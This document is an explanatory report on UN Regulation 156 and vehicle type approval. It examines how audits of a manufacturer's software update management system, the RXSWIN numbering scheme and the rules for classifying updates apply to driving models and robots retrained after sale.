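# UN vehicle software-update rules as a model for approving driving systems and robots that change after deployment

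## How vehicles are approved and why software updates are a problem

UN Regulation No. 156 is an international rule on software updates in road and farm vehicles. A manufacturer that wants to sell vehicles with updatable software must first show a government authority that it has sound procedures for preparing, checking, recording and delivering updates. The authority audits those procedures and issues a certificate that lasts at most three years. It also approves each vehicle type, as it would for brakes or lamps. The regulation came into force in January 2021, and the European Union and Japan have since made it compulsory in stages for new vehicles.

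Many driving functions and a growing number of robots now run on models trained on data, and their makers keep changing those models after sale. The version an authority tests may be out of use a few months later. Regulation 156 partly addresses this problem by having authorities approve the manufacturer's process for making changes as well as the product. How well this works for learned systems depends in part on the underlying approval system, which dates from 1958 and initially covered vehicle equipment and parts.

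### Type approval step by step

Type approval is an authority's decision that a vehicle design meets a regulation, made before vehicles of that design go on sale. The international system is based on a UN treaty usually called the 1958 Agreement, which its members last overhauled in 2017. According to UNECE's *World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29)* (2019), the treaty had 56 parties and 149 annexed technical regulations in 2019. The parties included most European countries, the EU itself, Japan, Australia and South Korea. Each regulation covers one subject, such as steering or lighting, and each country chooses which ones to apply.

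The Council of the European Union's *ANNEX to the Council Decision on the approval* (2015) contains the treaty text that sets out the procedure. For any given type, the manufacturer first applies to the approval authority of only one country, such as the RDW in the Netherlands or the Vehicle Certification Agency in the United Kingdom. The application includes an information document, which describes the type in detail with any necessary drawings and pictures. The manufacturer also supplies as many vehicles or parts as the tests require.

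A technical service, which is a testing or auditing organisation that the authority has designated, then performs or supervises the tests. The authority selects the variant of the design likely to do worst and records its reasons, so the service does not test every variant. This practice is known as "worst-casing". For a braking regulation, the worst variant might be the heaviest version of a van. The method works as long as engineers can tell beforehand which variant is the worst.

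Besides the test results, the authority must check before granting an approval that the factory can keep making the same product, a requirement called conformity of production. It can assess the manufacturer's quality management itself, leave that to a technical service, or accept a certificate under ISO 9001, the general international standard for quality management. It agrees a plan of regular checks with the manufacturer and reviews the controls at least once every three years. Inspectors may pick samples at random for physical testing. The manufacturer certifies that each vehicle it puts on the market is identical to the approved product.

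Once the authority has granted the approval, every other country that applies the same regulation must accept it without further tests or paperwork. This mutual recognition is the system's main commercial attraction. The RDW's *Type Approval process* explains that one European type approval is valid in all EU member states. A country that later finds non-conforming vehicles reports them to the authority that granted the approval, which must ensure that the manufacturer corrects the fault. If the vehicles breach the technical requirements and stay uncorrected for three months, the authority must withdraw the approval, though it can extend that period once by up to three months if no other country objects.

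The treaty allows for design changes during production. The manufacturer must report without delay any change to the details in its information document. If the authority thinks the change is unlikely to harm safety or environmental performance appreciably, and the type still complies, it issues revised pages and calls the amendment a "revision". If the change requires further inspections or tests, or alters the details on the official approval form, the amendment is an "extension". A larger change may need a new approval. The approval number ends in a two-digit count of extensions.

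### WP.29, GRVA and the countries without type approval

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, known by its old committee symbol, WP.29, maintains these rules. It is a permanent working party of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) in Geneva, though any UN member may take part. Manufacturers' associations and other non-governmental organisations attend as advisers, but only governments vote. A new regulation under the 1958 Agreement needs four-fifths of the votes cast and then takes effect unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months.

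Six specialised working parties draft the rules. One of them, the Working Party on Automated/Autonomous and Connected Vehicles (GRVA), handles automated driving, cyber security and software updates. WP.29 formed it in 2018 out of an older group on brakes and running gear.

In the United States, by contrast, no authority approves a car before it goes on sale. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets federal standards, and each manufacturer certifies that its own vehicles meet them, an arrangement called self-certification. NHTSA says that it tests vehicles periodically for compliance and that manufacturers must also keep their products free of safety-related defects. The US, Canada and China belong to a parallel treaty, the 1998 Agreement, which produces global technical regulations for each country to turn into its own law. The treaty does not provide for mutual recognition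 of approvals, because many of its members do not issue them.

There is no global technical regulation on software updates. When the drafting group presented its recommendations for both treaties to GRVA in 2021, its speaker explained that acceptance criteria were hard to define because they would depend on how a vehicle is equipped, according to the session report kept by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rulemaking. If experts cannot define criteria that fit every vehicle, an authority needs a source of assurance other than a standard test.

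### A fixed approval and a changing car

The classic procedure approves a design as it stood on a certain date. The information document describes that design, and the technical service tests it. Conformity of production keeps the factory building to that design, but it does not cover cars after they leave the factory. From then on, the main official check on most cars is the periodic roadworthiness inspection, in which inspectors use ordinary equipment and dismantle nothing. They can find a worn brake, but they would have little chance of noticing that the braking software differed from the approved version unless the car carried some readable sign of it.

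This gap matters because manufacturers can now use wireless updates to alter the steering or braking of large numbers of cars overnight, years after selling them. Zastrow (2021), in *UN Regulation 156 Software Update & Software Updates Management System*, gave the industry's reasons for wanting a rule. He worked for the carmaker Stellantis and chaired the technical committee of OICA, the international association of vehicle manufacturers. Carmakers intended to add new functions, such as driver assistance, to vehicles already registered, and the regulation was meant to ensure that a vehicle's software "is and stays compliant with vehicle type approval".

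Zastrow gives an example based on Regulation 79, the UN regulation on steering. A car has a steering approval with no extensions, and its approval-relevant software has the identification number 0023. The manufacturer defines this number, which is called an RXSWIN, where the X stands for the regulation. The manufacturer then writes new steering software that affects compliance. It informs the authority, obtains extension 01 of the approval, and gives the new software the number 0024. It also notifies the authorities that vehicles already on the road may receive 0024. The owner gets the update only after these steps. At the next periodic inspection, an official can read the number and check that the software is authorised.

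WP.29 adopted Regulation 156 in June 2020, together with Regulation 155 on cyber security. Regulation 156 entered into force on 22 January 2021, according to UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021). By April 2026, GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 156* listed 61 contracting parties.

The regulation covers passenger and goods vehicles, trailers, agricultural tractors and their trailers, and towed farm equipment, but only if they permit software updates. The Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating* still listed agricultural vehicles in May 2026, although the farm machinery industry had asked for an exemption. In the EU, the regulation became mandatory in July 2022 for new vehicle types whose manufacturers send out updates after registration that affect approved characteristics. It has applied to new types generally since July 2024, and since July 2026 to every new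 complete vehicle whose manufacturer sends such updates, including vehicles of older types.

Two definitions in the regulation matter later. The English text from the UN (2021) defines software as the "part of an Electronic Control System that consists of digital data and instruction" and a software update as "a package used to upgrade software to a new version". The definition of an update expressly includes a change of configuration parameters. The rule therefore covers data as well as program code, and a manufacturer that sends out new settings without changing the code is still making an update.

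The Vehicle Certification Agency notes that Regulations 155 and 156 require a very different approach from conventional regulations because they are based on audits. Manufacturers submit their management systems for assessment, and the agency interviews the people responsible. Regulation 156 requires an audit of the software update management system (SUMS), the manufacturer's organised procedures for handling updates. An applicant for type approval under the regulation must first hold a certificate for its SUMS.

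Governments have been slower to trust one another's audits than one another's tests. An audit produces a judgement about a company, which is harder for a foreign official to accept than a brake-test figure that can be checked against a limit. At a GRVA session in September 2025, according to the report on GlobalAutoRegs, several delegations opposed automatic mutual recognition of management-system certificates, while industry representatives said some situations might need it. Germany has since described a case in which one authority issued the certificate and another the type approval, which caused problems for both assessment and enforcement. In March 2026 it proposed that the same authority should issue both. The United Kingdom replied that this would have huge consequences for manufacturers that use several authorities, and that ISO 9001 certificates carry no such condition.

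The older approval system still does not fit software updates well. An action plan of November 2025, summarised on GlobalAutoRegs, starts from the premise that vehicles must comply with Regulation 156 at several points in their lives, not only when they reach the market. It calls for a new way of numbering approval extensions to take account of software updates; the present two digits allow only 99. A proposal of May 2026 would amend thirteen regulations at once so that a manufacturer could obtain separate approvals for the software in new cars and in cars already registered. Under the older system, an approval served little purpose after the last car was built. The proposal would also make clear that a model does not count as discontinued while its manufacturer is still seeking extensions for updates to registered vehicles. GRVA was still working on a version of the proposal in September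 2026.

### When the software is learned from data

All of this is harder when vehicle software is learned from data rather than written by hand, as is increasingly the case. A learned policy is a model, trained on data, that turns sensor input into driving or robot actions. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, of which there may be millions or billions. An end-to-end system uses one large learned model to go from sensor input to control output, with no separate hand-written stage that decides, for example, who has right of way.

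Suppose a car uses a model that turns camera images into steering and speed commands, and the manufacturer learns that the car brakes too late for cyclists coming out of side streets. The manufacturer gathers recordings of such encounters, trains the model further on them, and sends the result to its customers. Retraining is this changing of the weights at the manufacturer, and a release is the fixed version, weights included, that the cars then install. Similarly, if a warehouse robot that picks parcels out of a bin keeps dropping soft plastic bags, its maker can retrain the policy on recordings of failed grasps and issue a new release to every warehouse.

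The robot might instead adjust its own weights during the shift as it learns which grips hold. This on-board learning produces no software release.

On a plain reading, Regulation 156 covers the retrained car, because weights are digital data and the manufacturer delivers them in a package. On-board learning fits the definitions badly, since the software changes with no package for anyone to check, number or record. The regulation does not cover the warehouse robot, however its software changes, because the robot is not a vehicle in any of the listed categories.

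The assumptions behind type approval are also harder to apply to retraining. When an engineer rewrites a hand-coded rule, a reviewer can read the changed lines and work out which other functions rely on them. Retraining a model on cyclists may slightly change a great many weights, and a reviewer cannot tell from the weights alone whether the car now behaves differently towards pedestrians or parked lorries. A case that the old release handled correctly and the new one does not is called a regression. There is also no obvious worst case, like the heaviest van, that the authority could choose beforehand and test on behalf of all the others.

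Type approval already has a precedent for trusting a process. Authorities audit a factory's controls and inspect a sample of its cars rather than every one. This works because each car should match the approved one, and an inspector can compare the two. But an update process is meant to produce something different from what the authority tested. If releases come every few weeks and each contains a model that nobody can check line by line, the authority cannot examine every change itself. Can it instead approve the manufacturer's process for changing the system, and if so, what must someone still test in each release?

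## What an authority audits before it certifies an update process

Regulation 156 requires both a SUMS certificate and an approval for each vehicle type. The manufacturer must enclose the certificate when it applies for type approval, and the authority may not grant that approval until it has verified that the manufacturer has satisfactory procedures for managing updates.

The Dutch authority, RDW, or a technical service it has designated first audits the SUMS, and RDW then issues the certificate, according to RDW's *Software updates*. RDW's experts then carry out tests, or validate tests by others, before the manufacturer applies for type approval. The manufacturer remains responsible for its software throughout the vehicle's life.

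The UN template for the certificate has blanks for the manufacturer's name and address, the date of the checks, the authority that made them, a report number and an expiry date, but none for a vehicle model or software version. One certificate can therefore support the approval of many vehicle types, and the authority issues it before most of the updates it will cover exist.

Auditors interpret the requirements using a guidance document from a UN working group on cyber security and software updates. The guidance is not binding, but it gives a good idea of what an auditor expects to see. WP.29 endorsed it in November 2020 and formally adopted it in March 2021, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *RE3* (2020). ICAT's *Interpretation manual for AIS 190* (2024), which covers India's national version of Regulation 156, reproduces the guidance for Indian test agencies and adds material from Japanese certification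 manuals.

### What the process has to do

Paragraph 7.1 of the regulation contains 22 numbered requirements for a SUMS, most of them about keeping track of software. In the earlier example, the manufacturer has retrained its driving model to brake earlier for cyclists and now wants to send the new release to its customers.

First, the regulation requires the manufacturer to have a process that uniquely identifies every software version in an approved system, along with the relevant hardware. Each version needs "integrity validation data", such as a hash, which is a short code computed from a file. If anyone alters the file, its hash no longer matches the original. For a retrained driving model, the hash would have to cover the weights as well as the program code. The manufacturer could then confirm that a particular car runs the weights it released, though the hash would not show how the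 car drives with them.

The manufacturer must also be able to find other systems that depend on the updated one. If the emergency brake shares a camera model with the updated system, retraining that model may change when the brake operates. In its manual, ICAT tells manufacturers to consider every system that has an interface with the updated system, including those that affect theft protection or energy efficiency. It accepts that a process can trace such effects only so far. An important limit for learned software is that the requirement concerns dependencies between systems, and a single end-to-end model has no interface that an engineer could list between its handling of cyclists and its handling of pedestrians.

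The authority next audits how the manufacturer chooses which cars to update. The manufacturer might start with a group, such as all diesel cars of one type, but it must be able to identify the individual vehicles in that group, by chassis number once they are registered. Before releasing the update, it must check that the update is compatible with the last known hardware and software of those cars. The manual says "last known" because an owner or mechanic may have modified a car without the manufacturer's knowledge. It also lists regression testing as a consideration. Here, that means checking that the update works with the software and hardware already on the car, which is narrower than checking whether a retrained model has become worse at some driving task.

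The manufacturer must also have a process for determining whether an update affects any existing type approval, informing vehicle users, and supplying information to the authorities.

For every update, the manufacturer keeps a record of:

- its purpose and the systems it may affect
- whether any of those systems have type approval, and whether the manufacturer sought approval for the change
- the configuration of the approved systems before and after
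- the target vehicles and their compatibility
- how and under what conditions the update can run
- confirmation that the update will run safely and securely, and that it has passed verification and validation

Under the guidance, manufacturers should also write down the reasoning behind their decisions about approved systems so that an auditor can examine it. A single record can cover a series of routine updates, such as map data that the manufacturer sends regularly in the same format, if the updated system does not have type approval.

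After an accident, these records would help an investigator find out which release the manufacturer had sent to a car and which other cars were due to receive it. But the list doesn't require the manufacturer to record what data it used for retraining or how it chose that data. If the new model brakes later for pedestrians than the old one did, the required records may not help explain why.

The manufacturer must also show how it prevents tampering with an update before delivery and how it protects the delivery system. This can include checking software from suppliers. The protection must be "reasonable", which ICAT's manual takes to mean that the manufacturer can argue from evidence that its process is sufficient to meet the threat. The manufacturer may rely on the cyber security management system it already needs under Regulation 155.

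The manufacturer also needs a procedure for assessing whether a wireless update that runs while someone is driving could affect safety. If a wireless update requires skilled work, such as recalibrating a sensor afterwards, it may proceed only when a person with that skill is present or in control of the process.

### What auditors accept as evidence

A manufacturer can demonstrate compliance through documents, presentations, an audit or a combination, and it agrees the format with the testing body beforehand. For most of the processes, ICAT's manual suggests much the same set of documents: an organisation chart showing which department does the work, a workflow chart, the written operating procedures and a sample result. In many cases the sample can use dummy data, so a manufacturer could, for example, show how it would identify the cars due for an update without using a real update or real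 cars.

This is reasonable for a first audit, because a new manufacturer may not have sent out any updates yet. Under the guidance, a company that has already used its record-keeping process could show the resulting documents. Organisation charts and dummy results can establish that a procedure exists and that someone is responsible for it, but they provide little evidence of how often the procedure catches a bad update.

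The manual also limits how closely the auditor needs to look at the software. When a manufacturer assesses how an update affects approved systems, its procedure must make the specific content of the change clear, but only "up to the control design level", so nobody has to examine the code. For hand-written software, a reviewer can learn a good deal about what has changed from a design description, such as a new speed limit for a lane-change function. But retraining can change the car's behaviour without changing the control design. At that level, the manufacturer might then report only that it had replaced the weights.

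Manufacturers can support their case with standards. The guidance suggests ISO 27001, on information security, for storing records safely, and ISO 10007, on configuration management, for tracking versions and changes. It also refers repeatedly to ISO 9001. When the working group presented its draft in 2020, Spain's expert questioned that reference because the standard is so general.

A later, more specific standard, ISO 24089:2023 (*Road vehicles – Software update engineering*), sets requirements for software updates. The Vehicle Certification Agency describes it as the closest applicable standard to Regulation 156. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2025) summarises an amendment to the interpretation document that maps the regulation's requirements to those of the standard. The mapping helps manufacturers that already follow ISO 24089 organise their evidence and gives auditors in different countries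 a common reference.

ISO 24089 remains optional, however. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2026) describes a further revision of the interpretation document, which still presents the whole document as non-mandatory guidance and cites the standard only in support. The manufacturer must still satisfy the authority that its processes meet the regulation, but it has considerable freedom in designing them. *From Requirements to Certification*, by Henle, Hohl and colleagues, offers carmakers a framework for turning the requirements into a working SUMS.

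### No minimum standard for testing

Only one of the 22 requirements, paragraph 7.1.3.3, deals directly with how well the manufacturer tests its software. It requires the processes for verifying and validating software to be "appropriate". Verification usually means checking software against its specification, and validation means checking that it works as intended in use.

The guidance does little to make this more precise. ICAT's manual defines appropriate processes as those that "meet a justifiable level of expectation". The manufacturer should be able to argue, using claims and evidence, that its processes reach that level, and it may refer to standards and best practice. The manufacturer primarily determines how much testing is adequate for a given update, though the testing body may confirm this at an audit. The required record for each update is a confirmation that the software passed.

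The regulation sets no minimum number of test cases and no maximum failure rate, and it does not require a new release to perform at least as well as the old one. Suppose two manufacturers retrain their models to handle cyclists better. One replays thousands of recorded encounters with all kinds of road users and blocks the release if the new model handles too many of those encounters worse than the old one did. The other tests only the cyclist cases it set out to fix. Both could have a written procedure, follow it and record a pass. A good auditor might object to the second procedure, but would have no figure in the regulation to cite.

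Regulation 156 sets no single test threshold because it covers updates to everything from the radio to the steering, and no one threshold could fit them all. Performance limits belong in the regulations on systems such as brakes and steering, and the manufacturer has to take any update that affects compliance with one of those regulations back to the authority. This works fairly well where the other regulation has a measurable limit, such as a stopping distance, but less well for a learned driving function whose safety depends on thousands of different traffic situations, because a short set of approval tests can cover only a few of them. The quality of the manufacturer's own validation then matters much more, but the requirements for the software update management system (SUMS) are least specific about that validation.

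In 2020 CITA, the international association of vehicle inspection bodies, proposed clarifying the requirement to make information available to authorities. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the working group, GRVA, did not support the proposal because members had agreed that the interpretation document should not indirectly add requirements to the regulation. By the same reasoning, setting a minimum standard for validation would require amending the regulation itself.

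### Safeguards in the vehicle

In the second layer, the manufacturer submits a representative vehicle, and the authority or its technical service tests whether the manufacturer has implemented the measures it documented. They test by sampling, sometimes together with the manufacturer.

Every vehicle type must protect the authenticity and integrity of updates. The car might do this by checking a digital signature, which shows that the package came from the manufacturer and that nobody has altered it since. The manufacturer must also protect the software identification numbers or version numbers on the car against unauthorised changes.

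Paragraph 7.2 adds requirements for wireless updates. If an update fails or stops halfway, the car must be able to restore the previous version or enter a safe state, which the regulation defines as an operating mode "without an unreasonable level of risk". The manufacturer decides what that state is, and ICAT notes in its manual that it may involve reduced functionality. For example, a car might disable lane-keeping until a workshop can repair it. ICAT also asks manufacturers to explain how the car would respond to events such as a power cut, a lost mobile signal or a faulty control unit.

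An update may start only if the car has enough power to finish it and to recover if it fails. If installing the update could affect safety, technical means must ensure that the car is in a suitable state first. If installation while driving might be unsafe, the manufacturer must show how it will prevent anyone from driving the car, or using functions that could interfere with the update, until the update has finished.

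The manufacturer must also show how it can inform the user before the update starts. The information covers:

- the purpose of the update
- any changes to the car's functions
- how long it will take
- which functions will be unavailable in the meantime
- any instructions for carrying it out safely

After an update, the user must be able to learn whether it succeeded and what changed. According to ICAT's manual, a user who has authorised all future updates in advance need not be told about each one.

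These protections are useful, and an authority can test many of them physically. A technical service can interrupt an update and see whether the car recovers, or offer it a package with an invalid signature and see whether the car rejects it. But the protections mainly guard against updates that go wrong during delivery or installation. If the retrained model installs perfectly and then brakes too late for pedestrians, the signature is still valid, the battery was full, and the car correctly reports success. The manufacturer would not have to restore the previous version, because that requirement applies only to a failed or interrupted update. Its notice to the owner could truthfully describe earlier braking for cyclists and omit the problem with pedestrians, since the manufacturer can describe only the changes it knows about.

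Regulation 156 does not require that a car be able to return to an earlier software release at any time. A manufacturer could add this ability, and would have good reason to do so for learned software.

### How long the certificate lasts

To obtain a SUMS certificate, the manufacturer submits a signed declaration and documents describing its system. In the UN's model declaration, the manufacturer attests that the necessary processes "are installed and will be maintained". The authority or its technical service then assesses the manufacturer, which must demonstrate that it has the processes it declared.

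A certificate lasts up to three years. The authority that issued it may check at any time whether the manufacturer still complies, and the manufacturer can lose the certificate if it does not. The RDW describes its checking as continuous, though it relies on information and cooperation from the manufacturer. Under the interpretation document, the authority should also periodically review whether the manufacturer's processes and decisions were appropriate. According to ICAT's manual, this review includes auditing a sample of the records. The review is especially important for updates that the manufacturer sent without contacting the authority, which the authority may otherwise have no reason to examine.

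The manufacturer must report any change that affects the relevance of the certificate. The authority then consults the manufacturer and decides whether to make new checks. Suppose a company replaces hand-written driving software with an end-to-end model. Its old validation process might have relied on engineers reviewing code and testing individual functions, while the new one relies on simulation and recorded drives. This change seems clearly worth reporting, because the authority's earlier audit would have examined methods the company no longer uses. But the regulation does not list which changes count, so the manufacturer must first judge for itself whether a change needs reporting.

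When the three years are up, the authority makes another assessment. If the result is positive, it issues a new certificate or extends the old one for three more years.

Under paragraph 6.10, a manufacturer's existing type approvals remain valid if its certificate expires. Without this rule, a missed renewal could halt sales of cars whose design had not changed. The manufacturer would still need a certificate to apply for approval of a new vehicle type under the regulation.

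The rule means that a car's approval can outlast the last successful audit of the process that updates it. ICAT's manual calls for a valid SUMS before the first update to a vehicle, but it does not specify whether a manufacturer may keep sending later updates after its certificate expires. Paragraph 6.10 covers only expiry and does not address what happens to existing approvals if an authority withdraws the certificate because the process has failed. These points could matter a good deal for cars that stay on the road for 15 years. In May 2026 the working group was reviewing proposals on the continued validity of approvals, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

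Certificates also depend on the version of the regulation. The 01 series of amendments became binding on 4 June 2026, after no country had objected within six months, according to the United Nations' *Amendements au Règlement de l'ONU n° 156* (2026). The amendments affect the rules on software identification numbers, among other things. GlobalAutoRegs notes that manufacturers may have to change their management systems to comply, so the new declaration and certificate state which series they cover. An authority can then see whether an audit addressed the current or original requirements.

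### Which authority should issue the certificate

The two layers need not come from the same authority at present, which is what Germany's proposal of March 2026 would change.

Germany argued that having a single authority certify a manufacturer's SUMS and approve its cars would allow a more complete evaluation, and the regulation's wording helps explain why. If authority A certifies the SUMS and authority B approves a car, B must make sure that the manufacturer's update arrangements are satisfactory, but A carried out the audit and holds the report. B can ask the manufacturer for records, but if they look poor, paragraph 6 gives B no express right to reopen A's audit and does not oblige A to share its findings.

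The UK objected partly because a management system covers a manufacturer's whole organisation. If the manufacturer uses several authorities, a strict rule could force each of them to audit that same organisation. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UK suggested leaving the text as it was for the short term. Different authorities could continue to issue the two documents if they voluntarily accepted each other's work, and new wording would govern how they exchanged information.

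Both sides have a point, but learned software strengthens the German one. An authority can judge a brake test without knowing much about how the company is organised, but to judge a test of a retrained driving model, it needs to know how the manufacturer chose the scenarios and whether it had already used them for training. Much of that knowledge would come from auditing the process. Authorities could share it without duplicate audits if the second authority received the audit report as well as the certificate, because the certificate contains almost no detail.

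In May 2026 France, Germany, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom jointly proposed amending the requirements for approval authorities in Regulations 155 and 156. Britain's participation suggests that the two sides had found some common ground. In September the working group still listed the arrangements between authorities among the proposals under review, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposed changes to GRVA/2026/27*.

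## How a manufacturer decides whether an update needs new approval

A SUMS certificate means the authority has accepted that the manufacturer can tell which updates affect an existing approval and will submit those to the authority. It does not authorise the updates themselves, even though the authority sees few of them while the certificate lasts. An update that changes how a car steers may still need the authority's agreement, however recent the certificate.

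Much therefore depends on how the manufacturer classifies its updates, which it usually does before the authority knows they exist.

### The manufacturer's questions

The sorting rules are in paragraphs 7.1.1.8 to 7.1.1.10 of Regulation 156, which Glama's *un-r156.json* reproduces in their original version. Each paragraph requires a process to "assess, identify and record" certain effects of an update. Together they amount to six questions:

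1. Does the update affect any system that has type approval? The manufacturer must consider both the parameters that define the system and the parameters that the authority used to approve it.
2. Does it add, alter or enable a function that was absent or switched off when the authority approved the vehicle, or alter or disable anything else that legislation defines?
3. Would entries in the information package, the file behind the approval, have to change?
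4. Would the existing test results no longer cover the vehicle?
5. Would any other change to the vehicle's functions affect its approval?
6. Does the update affect some other system that the vehicle needs for safe and continued operation, or change what the vehicle can do compared with when it was registered?

Carmakers sometimes sell cars with dormant functions and switch them on later, perhaps for a fee. Because the second question includes the word "enable", the manufacturer must assess this change as it would assess new software, even if the code was in the car at approval and unlocking it means changing a single setting.

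The fourth question is the hardest, because the regulation does not explain how a manufacturer should know that old test results still hold. The manufacturer could argue from the design that the changed code does not affect the behaviour the technical service tested, or it could repeat the tests itself. The first option is mostly unavailable for a retrained model. The question also covers only behaviour that the approval tests cover. If an update changes how the car behaves in a situation that no approval test includes, the old results can remain valid.

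The sixth question compares the car with its state at registration, while the others concern its approval. Authorities approve cars by type, but countries register each car individually, and the registration certificate may include details that an update can change, such as engine power. Zastrow listed this as an open point in 2021. Type approval law allows an authority to extend an approval, but registration law or an operating permit governs the individual car on the road. He wanted countries to harmonise those laws so that registered cars could receive updates that affect their approval. His flowchart includes changing the registration certificate "if necessary". According to GlobalAutoRegs, EReg, an association of registration authorities, has since given the UN working group a report on "dynamic vehicle characteristics", meaning data about a vehicle that keep changing during its life.

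If the answer to the sixth question is "yes", paragraph 7.1.1.10 itself requires only that the manufacturer record that answer. Suppose an update affects a battery controller that has no type approval but can cut power to the motor. The manufacturer must identify and record that effect, but if the answers to the other questions are "no", it has no approval to extend under Regulation 156.

The manufacturer's record of the update has separate entries for whether it affects an approved system's compliance with the requirements and whether it affects any approval parameter. The answers can differ because an update might change a value from one permitted setting to another, so the system still meets every requirement but no longer matches its description in the approval file.

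Nobody outside the company has to see these answers before the update goes out. The manufacturer therefore has an incentive to answer "no", which lets it send the update the same night, whereas a "yes" means paperwork, a wait, and possibly tests. The authority can examine the reasoning later, when it samples records, but by then the software may have been in use for a year or more. Even engineers who sincerely believe a fix is harmless would feel this pressure when they want to release it, so the incentive doesn't imply that manufacturers often cheat.

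### What the authority can answer

If the update affects an approval, the manufacturer notifies the authority that granted it. For a change to steering, this is the authority that granted the steering approval under Regulation 79, which may not be the one that certified the manufacturer's software update management system (SUMS).

Paragraph 8 of Regulation 156 applies to the approval granted under that regulation, for example when a manufacturer changes how its cars receive updates. The manufacturer must notify the authority of every modification that affects the vehicle's technical performance or the documentation that the regulation requires. The authority may then accept that the modified vehicle still complies with the requirements and documentation of the earlier approval, or require a further test report from the technical service. Other UN regulations have similar clauses for their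 own subjects.

The authority then confirms, extends or refuses the approval and notifies the other countries that apply the regulation, specifying the alterations. The UN form for this notice has a line for stating why an approval was extended, and the authority can also use the form to announce that it has withdrawn an approval. If the authority refuses, the existing approval should still cover the existing software, so the cars stay on the old version.

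Paragraph 8 sets no deadline for the authority's answer. A delay hardly matters for a new convenience function, but it matters more when an update repairs a brake fault and changes how the brakes perform, because drivers keep the faulty version while the authority considers the repair.

### What the software identification number shows

Once the authority has extended an approval, an inspector can use the RXSWIN to tell whether a car's software falls under the old approval or the extended one. The manufacturer assigns one RXSWIN for each regulation. If three control units contribute to steering, a single Regulation 79 RXSWIN covers the relevant software on all three. If one unit contributes to both steering and braking, two RXSWINs cover its software.

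An RXSWIN can be an arbitrary code, like the 0023 in Zastrow's example. The manufacturer must keep an auditable register that defines what each RXSWIN refers to. The register lists all the relevant software before and after each update, with version numbers and hashes. The manufacturer must also be able to check that the software versions on a component match the RXSWIN. It must be able to give authorities the register and the list of vehicles due for an update, for purposes such as market surveillance, recalls and periodic inspections.

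*Software update management systems according UNECE R156*, a page by the testing company UL, says the benefit is that the approval status of individual functions and their control units can be determined from a number read out of the vehicle. That is accurate, but an inspector cannot always tell from the number which software version is installed. Under paragraph 7.2.1.2.1, the manufacturer has to change the number only when a modification leads to an extension or a new approval. If a bug fix doesn't affect the approval, the manufacturer enters a new version and a new hash in the register and can keep the old number.

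Two cars with the same RXSWIN can therefore run different software. This doesn't matter to an inspector checking only whether the software is authorised, but an accident investigator would have to get the exact version from the manufacturer's register. A learned driving model's weights could be replaced several times without changing the RXSWIN, provided the manufacturer judged each time that the approval was unaffected.

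An inspector reads the number through an electronic interface, at minimum the standard diagnostic socket (the OBD port) that garages already use. Under the original version of the regulation, however, the car does not have to store the number. The manufacturer can instead declare to the authority which software versions belong to which approvals, and the inspector reads those versions from the socket. The manufacturer must renew this declaration whenever a declared version changes.

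### One car, three updates

One example is a family car with a large touchscreen, electronically controlled brakes and a function that helps the driver stay in lane. It has separate approvals for braking and steering and stores an RXSWIN for each.

The manufacturer first wants to send a new layout for the media screen. It traces the connections between the screen and the rest of the car and finds that this part of the display only controls music and podcasts. The update affects no approved system, no approval test involved the screen, and nothing in the approval file describes it. The manufacturer completes the record, makes information about the update available to the owner and sends it. No authority takes part, and neither RXSWIN changes. If the same display also showed the car's speed, the manufacturer would have to establish that the new layout left the speedometer as the authority had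 approved it, because speedometers have their own UN regulation.

The next update corrects diagnostic code in the brake control unit, which sometimes logs a false fault in cold weather. This time the update changes software in an approved system, so the manufacturer has to work through the remaining questions more carefully. The fix adds no function and changes no parameter in the approval file. The engineers show that the corrected code cannot affect brake pressure, and they repeat a few stopping tests as a check. The manufacturer concludes that the old test results still apply to the car. It enters the new version and hash in the register, keeps the same RXSWIN, and records that it did not seek approval.

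The authority may never learn of this fix unless it selects that record in an audit. If the manufacturer had chosen not to store RXSWINs in its cars, the authority would learn of the fix at once, because the change of software version would require a new declaration.

Suppose the brake fix also made pressure build up a few milliseconds later. The car might still stop well within the legal limit, but the technical service tested a car with slightly different brakes. The regulation requires the manufacturer to consider both whether the car still complies and whether the old test results still describe it. On a careful reading, the manufacturer should submit this version of the fix to the authority, which could accept it without another test. A less careful manufacturer might check only that the car stops within the limit and send the update to cars without consulting the authority.

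The last update makes the lane-keeping function steer more strongly to follow tighter bends. Suppose the approval file gives the function's maximum sideways acceleration, and the update raises it. An approval parameter has changed, an entry in the file is now wrong, and the tests on bends no longer represent what the car does. The manufacturer must notify the authority responsible for the steering approval. The authority will probably want a new test report, and if the results are satisfactory, it extends the approval. The manufacturer then assigns a new Regulation 79 number, leaves the braking number unchanged, and completes the remaining steps in Zastrow's example before offering the update to owners.

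The media screen and the steering change are easy to classify, and two competent manufacturers would probably classify each one the same way. Most of the risk lies with updates like the brake fix, which change software in an approved system and leave the manufacturer to judge whether the change needs new approval. Retrained driving models nearly always fall into this group.

### What the 01 series changed

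The original Regulation 156 sets rules for the RXSWIN only where a vehicle type uses one. WP.29 adopted the 01 series of amendments in November 2025, according to GlobalAutoRegs. These amendments make the number compulsory in most cases. An early draft from April 2024 would also have let countries phase out the first registration of vehicles without an RXSWIN by 2028, according to the same site.

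The scope of the new duty is still causing some confusion. According to a working paper for the UN group's June 2026 meeting, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a manufacturer that updates registered vehicles must assign an RXSWIN for every type approval it assesses during the update process, unless it plans no software updates for the system that the relevant regulation covers. On this interpretation, the maker of the family car would need numbers for braking and steering, but not for a system whose software it does not plan to update.

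The group has not settled what happens when the car does not store the RXSWIN. The June paper proposed dropping the duty to renew the declaration after every version change. In September Japan proposed an amendment that would drop this duty and have the manufacturer declare the link between software versions and RXSWINs instead. According to GlobalAutoRegs, by 20 November Japan had submitted a different text, which keeps the updated declarations and also requires a link that lets someone identify the right RXSWIN from the versions on the car. The later text seems better for inspectors, because a version number is of little use to them unless they can connect it to an approval.

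Japan also asked whether authorities other than the one that granted the approval should have access to the manufacturer's register, since only the granting authority appears to receive the access details. This is a practical problem for mutual recognition because a car with a Dutch approval may be inspected in another country for 15 years, and an official there who reads 0024 from the diagnostic socket needs a way to find out what it means.

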